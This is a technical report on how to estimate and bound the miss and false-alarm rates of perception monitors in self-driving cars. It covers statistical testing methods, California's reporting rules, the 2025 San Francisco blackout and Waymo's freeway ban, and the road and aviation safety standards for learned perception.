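In importance sampling, testers draw dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and weight each run by the real probability of its conditions divided by the probability used in the test. Suppose fog with low sun occurs on one drive in 1,000. The car has a hazardous miss on 1% of those drives and on one in a million of the others, so the overall rate is 1.1 per 100,000 drives. Ordinary simulation would need about 9 million runs to record 100 hazardous misses.

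If the engineers instead place half of 20,000 runs in fog with low sun, those 10,000 runs produce about 100 misses, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 1 per 100,000 drives. The other 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no miss, so the estimate leaves out about a tenth of the risk. If they contain one, its weight is about 2, and the estimate rises to ten times the true rate. The accuracy of importance sampling therefore depends on how well the engineers know which conditions produce misses. They also need to know how often each condition occurs, and Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically depend on validated simulation models or similarly detailed information.

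Splitting suits accidents that develop in stages. For example, the distance estimate can drift by more than 2 metres, then the monitor can fail to raise an alarm until it is too late to brake, and finally the car can hit the pedestrian. Suppose one drive in 100 reaches the first stage, and each later stage follows the one before it in one run out of 100. The engineers simulate 10,000 drives and save the state of the roughly 100 that reach the first stage. They restart each saved state 100 times with new random events, and do the same at the second stage. Multiplying the three measured shares gives an accident probability of one in a million after 30,000 runs. Ordinary simulation would need up to about 33 million runs for the same precision.

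The multiplication is valid here because the engineers measure each share only in runs that have already passed the earlier stages. But restarts from one saved state share a history, so a few unusual states can distort the result. Splitting needs a simulator that can restore its exact state, and it helps little if a single odd image causes the miss without any earlier stage. Both methods also depend on realistic simulated sensors.

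### Starting from prior evidence

The 299-hazard test does not use what the engineers already knew. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed before the test, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers can justify a complete one.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers state only what they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which prior that is. If the test contains no misses and the claim is a miss rate of at most 1%, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly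 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After n detected hazards, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 83 hazards instead of 299. If the engineers were only 10% confident beforehand, they would need 569. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths per mile. Showing that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers took 69 million miles with strong prior confidence that they were a hundred times safer, and 476 million with weak prior confidence.

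This prior can never support a claim stricter than 0.1%, however many hazards the monitor detects. The 90% also needs its own evidence, such as simulation results or verification of a simple backup system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who test a program for 1,000 hours and want to claim a median time to failure of a million hours. To justify that claim, the engineers essentially have to believe it before they start testing.

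The records must also distinguish false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad studied claims about a monitor's total error rate, which counts both. If a monitor makes one error after a long perfect run, an assessor who doesn't know which kind it was can regain 95% confidence in the claim after enough further decisions without an error. If the assessor knows it was a miss, further success may never be enough. The assessor's prior beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor makes only false alarms, in which case a miss proves that this monitor isn't good.

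The assessor can regain confidence by justifying a tiny minimum probability for each kind of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, this then takes about 10 trillion further decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one would calculate from the less detailed record. When the kinds of error are unknown, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

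### Deploying in stages

A company can also put a few cars on the road before the evidence is complete and add more as they prove safe. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept this if the expected safety is acceptable and the company can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly. One method, confidence bootstrapping, uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how likely the fleet is to avoid failures over a limited future period. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the method's inventors consider staged deployment inevitable because safety claims have a non-negligible probability of being wrong.

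According to a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, if a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure and an observer has no prior knowledge of it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 10,000 hours, the chance of getting through 1,000 more is 91%, but the chance of reaching 100,000 hours in total is only 10%, however small the stages. Small stages limit how many cars are exposed when the first failure comes, provided the company notices it and stops expanding. The company needs strong evidence from before deployment to make that failure unlikely.

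### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. Even a repair can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

Discarding all earlier evidence after each update would be wasteful if the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much that belief helps. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles without a death.

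| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

By the same formula, the car's monitor, after 83 detected hazards, needs to be tested on 24 more hazards at 99% confidence and 218 at 80%. The 218 is higher than the 83 needed for the old version because the engineers no longer have direct prior evidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, only a belief about how the two versions compare. Beyond a certain point, more success with the old version increases the testing needed for the new one. A record without misses makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and the new version could then be worse than the old one and still fit the evidence.

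The simulations by Terrosi and colleagues show how such a belief can be wrong, so engineers have to justify the 99% for the complete system, including the monitor and fallback.

Evidence also loses value when only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter driving accumulates. They leave software updates to future work.

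The type of update matters as well. If engineers only lower the alarm threshold, any recorded scores that triggered the old alarm would trigger the new one at least as early, so the evidence about misses largely carries over, but the engineers have to measure false alarms again. If they retrain the perception network, it may fail in new situations, and the old miss and false-alarm rates may no longer apply.

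## What can disengagement reports and fallback logs show?

After an update, evidence about the new version in real traffic comes from operators' logs and the reports they file with regulators. Operators can count false alarms from their ordinary logs because an alarm that triggers a fallback leaves an entry, and someone can check later whether the car needed to stop. They have to search for misses, because a miss leaves an entry only if it leads to harm or a near miss, or if a person or another sensor notices the error.

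### What each record contains

Since 2014, companies that test automated vehicles in California have had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. The release covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, but excludes commercial services, simulation, private roads and tests in other states.

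Crash reports follow a federal standing order from NHTSA. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets the state's rules for test vehicles, requires companies to send the DMV the same reports, as specified in the June 2025 version of the federal order. That requirement would continue in California even if the federal government withdrew its order. The DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, which could help show what information was available to a monitor.

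Operators can keep their own, much more detailed logs. These may list each alarm, the fallback it triggered and any request for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car without driving it. Engineers can also run a monitor without connecting it to the brakes and record when it would have raised an alarm. Each type of record fills different cells in the table of alarms and failures.

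| Record | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | Some, mixed with false alarms | Some, mixed with correct ones | Only if the safety driver noticed | No |
| Crash reports | Only if harm followed anyway | Only if the fallback led to a crash | Only if a crash followed | No |
| Fallback and remote-assistance logs | After review | After review | No | No |
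| Monitor running without acting | After review | After review | Only with another sensor or an audit | Only with another sensor or an audit |
| Random audit of quiet periods | No | No | Estimate | Estimate |

### California's new reports

In 2026 the California DMV replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements included precautionary and routine interventions and did not provide meaningful safety insights. The industry had opposed expanding the disengagement reports and argued that other measures relate more directly to safety.

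California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April. The new monthly reports for test vehicles start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day they were announced. A companion DMV *Order to Adopt* covers commercial fleets, which report every quarter.

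| Report | Test vehicles | Commercial fleets |
|---|---|---|
| System failures after which a person took over | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Immobilisations of driverless vehicles | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

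A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies have to report it even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened without the takeover.

The narrower definition removes many needless interventions from the record, but it may also remove misses. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car does not seem to have noticed a pedestrian. The old rules counted this as a disengagement. The company now has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or its performance was degraded, and a network that misjudges a distance in ordinary conditions may show no sign of either.

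The new reports also provide little information about how many failures start with perception. Companies have to describe the cause using categories such as software, hardware, weather and construction, but there is no separate category for perception. Any estimate of perception's share will therefore depend on how each company describes its software problems.

The hard-braking reports come closest to a public count of false alarms. They cover any braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and lowers the speed by at least 3 m/s. The company has to name the type of object the system perceived, and one option is "no recognized object". But if the system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report will list a pedestrian.

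The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). The car in the earlier examples brakes at 7 m/s², well above the threshold, but its needless stops on a 30 mph street would not appear in the reports.

### Why disengagements per mile do not rank systems

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that in 2025 Waymo drove 3.35 million test miles, Zoox 1.21 million and Nuro 157,561. Nuro recorded 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles, and the group took this as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi service that uses Nuro's technology. The California DMV warns that its reports are not designed for comparing companies.

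Reported takeover rates differ partly because companies drive in different places. Suppose two companies use the same system, which needs a takeover once in 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once in 500 miles in the city centre. If the first drives 90% of its miles in the suburbs and the rest in the centre, it reports 2.9 takeovers per 10,000 miles, while the second, with the opposite split, reports 18.1.

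The amount of testing also varies from year to year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4,498,066 miles for the year to November 2024, about half as many as in the years before and after. A company's disengagement rate can change simply because it moves its most reliable vehicles from testing into commercial service, where disengagements do not count.

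Safety drivers at different companies follow different instructions. If one company tells them to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait, the first will report more disengagements and may well have fewer crashes. Public rankings based on disengagements therefore give companies a reason to discourage early takeovers.

A car whose monitor misses fewer failures can look worse in a disengagement report. Suppose each alarm hands control to the safety driver, and engineers lower the alarm threshold so that the monitor catches 95 of 100 failures instead of 90. Misses fall from 10 to 5, but the company reports more disengagements.

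### Checking whether an alarm was needed

To check whether the camera's distance estimate was wrong when an alarm was raised, reviewers can compare it with a lidar measurement from the same moment. To check whether there was a hazard, they need a counterfactual replay, which estimates what would have happened without the alarm.

Engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator, switch off the fallback from the moment of the alarm and let the car continue. The result can be misleading because other people in the recording reacted to the real car. Suppose the real car brakes 25 metres before a pedestrian at the kerb, and she crosses because she sees it slowing down. In the replay, the car continues without braking and reaches her position 1.8 seconds later. If the simulated pedestrian follows the recorded path, the replay may show a collision, although the real pedestrian might have waited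 if the car hadn't slowed down.

One remedy is to repeat the replay with several models of how people behave. Suppose 30 of 200 alarms prevent a collision under every model, 120 prevent none under any model, and the results for the other 50 depend on the model. The share of correct alarms is then between 15% and 40%, a range that would not be visible from a replay with only one model.

A monitor that runs without acting avoids much of this problem, because the car drives on after each alarm and engineers can see what happens. The engineers still need a replay if a safety driver steps in. An older monitor that controls the brakes can also make the record misleading. For example, the new monitor might have raised an alarm half a second after the old one, still early enough to stop. If the old monitor's braking prevents that alarm, the record will wrongly suggest a miss.

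### Estimating misses from quiet periods

An operator can find misses that nobody noticed by checking a random sample of the periods without alarms. Suppose its cars drive for 10,000 hours in a month, and it divides this time into 600,000 one-minute segments. The monitor raises an alarm in 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 300 of these alarms were correct.

The operator then draws 3,000 of the 599,000 quiet segments at random. Reviewers compare the camera's distance estimates with lidar and find three segments in which the 2-metre bound failed without an alarm. The estimated number of misses is

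599,000 × 3 / 3,000 ≈ 600

| | Bound failed | Bound held |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 300 | 700 |
| No alarm | about 600 | about 598,400 |

The monitor's estimated recall is 300 / 900 = 33%, and its false-alarm rate is 0.12% of sound segments. The false-alarm rate is fairly precise, but recall is uncertain because the sample contained only three misses. The 95% interval for total misses runs from about 120 to 1,750, which puts recall between 15% and 71%. Even if the reviewers had found no misses, the upper bound would have been about 600 by the rule of three.

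The operator could review a larger share of the segments where it expects misses. Suppose 12,000 of the quiet segments have low sun. Reviewers check 1,500 of these and find 60 misses, so they estimate 480 misses in low sun, with an interval from about 370 to 610. They also check 1,500 of the other 587,000 segments and find none. The low-sun estimate is useful, but the other segments could still contain up to about 1,170 misses. This upper limit is higher than before because the operator can spare fewer reviews for ordinary conditions.

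Reviewers also make errors. If they wrongly report a failure in one of every 1,000 segments that have none, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false findings, as many as the real misses in the first example. A second reviewer should check every finding. Lidar can also fail in the same fog or spray as the camera, and an audit that relies on it would then not detect those misses.

### The San Francisco blackout

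On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. According to a company explanation quoted by Stanford CIS, a major power failure caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed responses. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported Waymo's statement that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the wider gridlock mainly to the scale of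 the outage and the number of disabled lights.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the figures that Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

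The stops disrupted emergency services and public transit. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A stopped robotaxi held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

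The city recorded 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, up from six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 reports mention several vehicles, but the city still recorded only a small fraction of the stops. SFMTA explains that staff put emergency work before paperwork. California's new reports would also omit about 96% of the stops, because a stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely.

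The figures do not show how many requests were unnecessary. A car that drove on may have needed the advice it received, or the junction may have cleared while it waited. To judge each stop, reviewers would need to know the car's request, the remote worker's answer and how long the exchange took. Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed data it gave the state. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for its fleet.

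Such a backlog can stop more than half of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and a remote worker takes one minute to answer. About 13 workers would be busy at any time, so a team of 30 has plenty of capacity. If a blackout raises the rate to five requests per hour of driving, the team can still answer only 1,800 requests an hour, which is enough for 360 moving cars. The other 440 would be stopped, waiting for help or receiving it, and each request would take almost 15 minutes. This can happen even though each request may be reasonable on its own, because the blackout triggers alarms in many cars at once and they all go to the same team.

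Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had announced a software update that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update in effect raises the threshold for asking for help. It should reduce needless stops, but a fallback log cannot show whether it also leads cars to cross when they should have waited.

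Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which both regulate robotaxis, said they were looking into the incident. The rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes. The DMV had published its first draft in April 2025, so the rules were not simply a response to the blackout.

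### Construction zones on freeways

In November 2026 the California DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that robotaxis had driven through construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had previously allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

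Under the DMV's rules, an imminent hazard is an operating condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury unless the company restricts or stops operations before an investigation is complete. The DMV can restrict a company to certain types of road without suspending its whole permit.

A car that drives into a construction zone without stopping leaves no entry in a log of stops. If a monitor should have recognised the zone, the incident was either a miss or an alarm that failed to change what the car did. Waymo could look for more such incidents by matching its recorded freeway trips with road agencies' records of lane closures, then reviewing a random sample of the trips that passed through a closure, whether or not anyone complained.

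## What do safety standards ask of a perception monitor?

The published standards for learned perception set no maximum miss rate. They give developers a method for finding their own limit, or require them to justify the one they chose. Waymo, for example, would still have to decide what share of construction zones its cars can acceptably fail to recognise, even if it knew the actual share. By contrast, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets numerical requirements for the monitors that aircraft depend on when navigating by satellite.

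### Editions and status

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in vehicles. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL Standards & Engagement, covers safety arguments for autonomous products. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposed rules, and the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324.

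| Document | Edition and status | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022; second edition at working-draft stage | A method; developers choose the limit |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | A duty to justify |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | A method |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, March 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 | Monitoring functions, without a limit on misses |
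| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | A development process |

The joint aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for supporting material that includes an analysis of reinforcement learning.

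EASA's rules are further from being final. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which arise when engineers specify a function badly or a component does not perform well enough. A broken camera cable falls under ISO 26262 instead. The car that hit a pedestrian in fog in the first section is a typical case for ISO 21448, because its camera, network and brakes all worked as designed. The insufficiency is the network's larger error in fog, and the fog is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency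 into dangerous behaviour. Needless hard braking can also be dangerous, so the standard covers false alarms as well as misses.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for such conditions, reduce the risk, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. To do so, they need an acceptance criterion, such as at most one collision per million kilometres. The standard describes several ways to justify a criterion, including a comparison with human drivers, and leaves the number to the developer. Engineers also need a validation target, which is the amount of testing that would support the criterion. In this example, the rule of three gives a target of about 3 million kilometres without a collision. A runtime monitor is one possible way to meet the criterion.

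The ISO standard also covers activities during operation, after the car goes on sale, and remote assistance that affects a vehicle's decisions and can lead to hazards. An analysis under the standard would therefore include the queue of unanswered requests in the San Francisco blackout.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds steps specific to machine learning. Engineers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, for example that the component's distance error stays below 2 metres within the ODD. They then show how the training data, the design and the tests support each requirement. The document also covers measures during operation, such as monitoring the component and reassessing it when conditions change. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a format ISO uses when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready.

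UL 4600 is built around the safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. They say it must show that the system will remain safe throughout its service life. Developers also need a plan for each kind of monitor alert, covering the immediate response, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the cause.

Under UL 4600, the developer must argue that the system detects its own faults, notices when it leaves its ODD, and responds safely in both cases. The developer decides what to claim but must support each claim with evidence. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the developer claims that the monitor misses at most 3 hazards in 1,000. If audits find that it misses 10 in 1,000, the claim is false and the safety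 case needs repair, even if nobody has been hurt. These indicators are separate from the reports that regulators require from fleets.

### EASA's guidance

EASA's concept paper is the most specific about what a monitor should observe. Issue 02, its guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them, contains four objectives on runtime monitoring. EASA expects an applicant to design the system so that it can:

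- check that its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05);
- check that its outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06);
- check that its confidence in those outputs is high enough (EXP-07);
- record the results of these three checks (EXP-08).

The two parts of EXP-05 need different monitors. Suppose one in twenty of a landing system's training images was taken at night. A single night landing is within the range of the training data. If half of all landings later take place at night, the distribution has changed, but a monitor can detect this only by comparing images from many flights. Its alarm should go to the engineers, since the change is no reason for the aircraft to abandon its approach.

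EASA also distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system. If an input is outside the ODD only, other functions should keep the system working as intended, for example by using a radio landing aid instead of the camera. If it is outside the operational domain, the system can no longer work as intended, and EASA expects an alert and a procedure that keeps the aircraft safe. Checking these boundaries may be easy for simple sensor data. For images, EASA suggests an OOD detector as one possible technique but sets no minimum detection rate.

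Engineers still have to decide where the boundaries of the two domains are. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these domains, and proposes a framework for doing so. If two applicants define the domains differently, the same alarm could count as correct for one and false for the other.

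The guidance sets no limit on misses, but an applicant who follows it will need one. In aviation, the more severe the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure has to be. Safety engineers traditionally calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for software, where they rely on a strict development process to keep errors out. For machine learning, EASA expects metrics from which the applicant can estimate the probability of each failure mode that matters for safety. The applicant can then compare these estimates with the safety objectives for the aircraft. The share of the allowed failure probability left for undetected errors is in effect a limit on the miss rate.

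Aviation assigns each item a development assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no items at level A or B. This would presumably also exclude a learned monitor at those levels, though a monitor made of conventional software might qualify. EASA also lists four types of change to a learned component, and the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again after any of them, even where an applicant can reuse other evidence.

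Issue 02 assumes that a person can override every decision the system makes. The proposed Issue 03 also covers advanced automation, in which the person may be at a remote location or absent, as EASA (2026) explained when it opened the draft for comment. In such a system, there might be no pilot on board to take over after an alarm or notice a miss. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they detect degraded performance and changes in the data after deployment. The paper sets no pass mark for the answers either.

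### The numbers in satellite navigation

ICAO sets three requirements for a navigation signal. The integrity requirement limits position errors that exceed a fixed alert limit without a timely warning. The time-to-alert requirement sets the longest acceptable delay before that warning. The continuity requirement limits unplanned interruptions, including those caused by false alarms.

| Phase of flight | Undetected dangerous error | Time to alert | Interruption |
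|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 1 in 10 million per hour | 5 minutes | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Near the airport | 1 in 10 million per hour | 15 seconds | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 2 in 10 million per approach | 6 seconds | 8 in 1 million per 15 seconds |

A receiver can help to meet the integrity limit with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In its basic version, this works as follows:

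1. The receiver measures its distance from each satellite in view. It has four unknowns to solve for, namely three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs four satellites for a position and a fifth for a check.
2. It computes the position that best fits all the measurements and adds up the remaining disagreement between them.
3. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is larger than normal noise can explain. The designers derive this threshold from the false-alarm rate they accept, typically 1 in 100,000 per hour.
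4. It calculates a protection level from the positions of the satellites. This is the largest position error that a fault in any one satellite could cause while having more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping the check.
5. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the receiver warns that it cannot monitor the position well enough for this phase of flight.

The usual calculation assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that a satellite in view develops a dangerous fault. Multiplying this by the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the limit of 1 in 10 million per hour. The multiplication is sound because the miss rate holds for the worst-placed satellite and for an error of any size that matters, so it doesn't depend on which faults are common.

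### What perception lacks

A perception monitor has no such guarantee because its miss rate changes with the mix of failures, as Popov and Strigini showed for software checkers. Engineers can describe a satellite fault as an error in one measured distance, but Dario and colleagues point out that most faults in a learned component cannot be described in a similar way in terms of images. They also note that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

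The camera also has no equivalent of the fifth satellite that RAIM uses to detect a fault. Successive frames are too similar to serve as independent checks, and a second network trained on similar images may make the same mistake. A lidar or radar can measure distance independently, which is the closest a car comes to the RAIM check, but engineers would need to know how often it fails at the same time as the camera.

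Step 5 is perhaps the hardest to reproduce. A navigation receiver can calculate from the satellites' positions that its check has become too weak. A perception monitor would need to estimate whether it would miss too many pedestrians in the current street and lighting, but its score normally doesn't provide this estimate.

The basic fault model for satellite navigation does not cover reflections from buildings, jamming or false signals, because these can affect several measurements at once. So a car in a city could not simply adopt the ICAO numbers, even for its position.

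### From a tolerable harm rate to a miss rate

Developers can still use the arithmetic behind those numbers, as long as they state their assumptions. Suppose the car may cause at most one collision per million km. A hazard here is a perception error that will lead to a collision unless the fallback prevents it. The engineers use these quantities, with invented values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
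|---|---|---|
| H | Tolerable collisions | 1 per 1,000,000 km |
| h | Hazards | 1 per 10,000 km |
| s | Share of hazards in which the fallback prevents a collision after a timely alarm | 99.5% |
| a | False alarms | 1 per 500 km |
| q | Share of false alarms that lead to a collision | 1 in 10,000 |
| m | Miss rate | to be calculated |

Collisions can follow a miss, a correct alarm with an unsuccessful fallback, or a false alarm. The total must not exceed H:

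h × [m + (1 − m)(1 − s)] + a × q ≤ H

Solving for m gives:

m ≤ [(H − a × q)/h − (1 − s)] / s

Over 10 million km, the car is allowed 10 collisions. Its 20,000 needless stops cause 2 of these. The car also meets 1,000 hazards, and in about 5 of them the fallback fails despite a timely alarm. That leaves 3 collisions for missed hazards, so the monitor may miss about 3 hazards in 1,000, or 0.30%.

The result is very sensitive to the other parts of the system. The next table uses the same tolerable harm and false alarms.

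| Distance between hazards | Fallback success | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 99.5% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 km | 99.9% | 0.70% |
| 10,000 km | 99.0% | None is low enough |
| 20,000 km | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 km | 99.5% | None is low enough |

If the fallback fails in 1% of hazards, it alone causes the full 10 collisions, so even a monitor that misses nothing would not meet the limit. Halving the number of hazards lets the monitor miss almost four times as large a share of them. Engineers who cannot improve the monitor may therefore do better to work on the brakes or the perception network.

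The allocation also limits false alarms. The earlier rate of one false alarm every 15 km would lead to about 67 collisions in 10 million km, far more than the 10 allowed from all causes.

The 0.30% has to apply to the hazards this network produces in the mix of conditions in which the car drives, and the 99.5% has to apply to the situations in which alarms occur. If fog makes both the monitor less accurate and the road slippery, using average values for both figures will give a limit that is too loose.

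### Should standards set a number?

A fixed limit would make it harder for developers to adjust the goal to fit the result. A developer who writes the acceptance criterion after seeing the test data can usually find one that the system meets, then support it with a well-argued safety case. Without a fixed limit, two companies could apply the same standard to the same car and reach different verdicts. Numbers also help engineers, because the allocation above exposes a weak fallback that a general claim of "adequate" monitoring would hide.

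But a monitor that raises constant alarms could meet a limit on the miss rate, so standards would also need to limit false alarms, as in navigation. The definition of a hazard matters just as much. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of difficult hazards and 0.1% of easy ones. If 2% of the hazards in the test are difficult, its miss rate is 0.3% and it passes. If half of them are difficult, its miss rate is 5%. A developer could meet the limit by counting more easy hazards, without making the car safer.

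Meeting a strict numerical limit can also take more evidence than anyone can collect in time. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.30% would require the monitor to detect about 1,000 hazards in a row. That would take about 10 million km, and a new perception network could make part of the evidence obsolete.

These objections apply mostly to a single miss rate required of all monitors. They are weaker against a limit on collisions, which outsiders can count without adopting the developer's definition of a hazard. A regulator could set that limit and require each developer to publish how it allocates the limit, with separate miss and false-alarm rates for each ODD. Aviation already works similarly. More severe failures must be rarer, and the applicant divides the allowed failure rate among the parts of the aircraft.

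Engineers could then use the safety performance indicators of UL 4600 to test the assumptions one by one, and errors in some of them would show up long before an error in the miss rate. Suppose the fleet finds 250 hazards in its first million km instead of the expected 100, or one every 4,000 km. With the same fallback, no miss rate would be low enough. The engineers would know this after a tenth of the distance they need to confirm the 0.30% miss rate.
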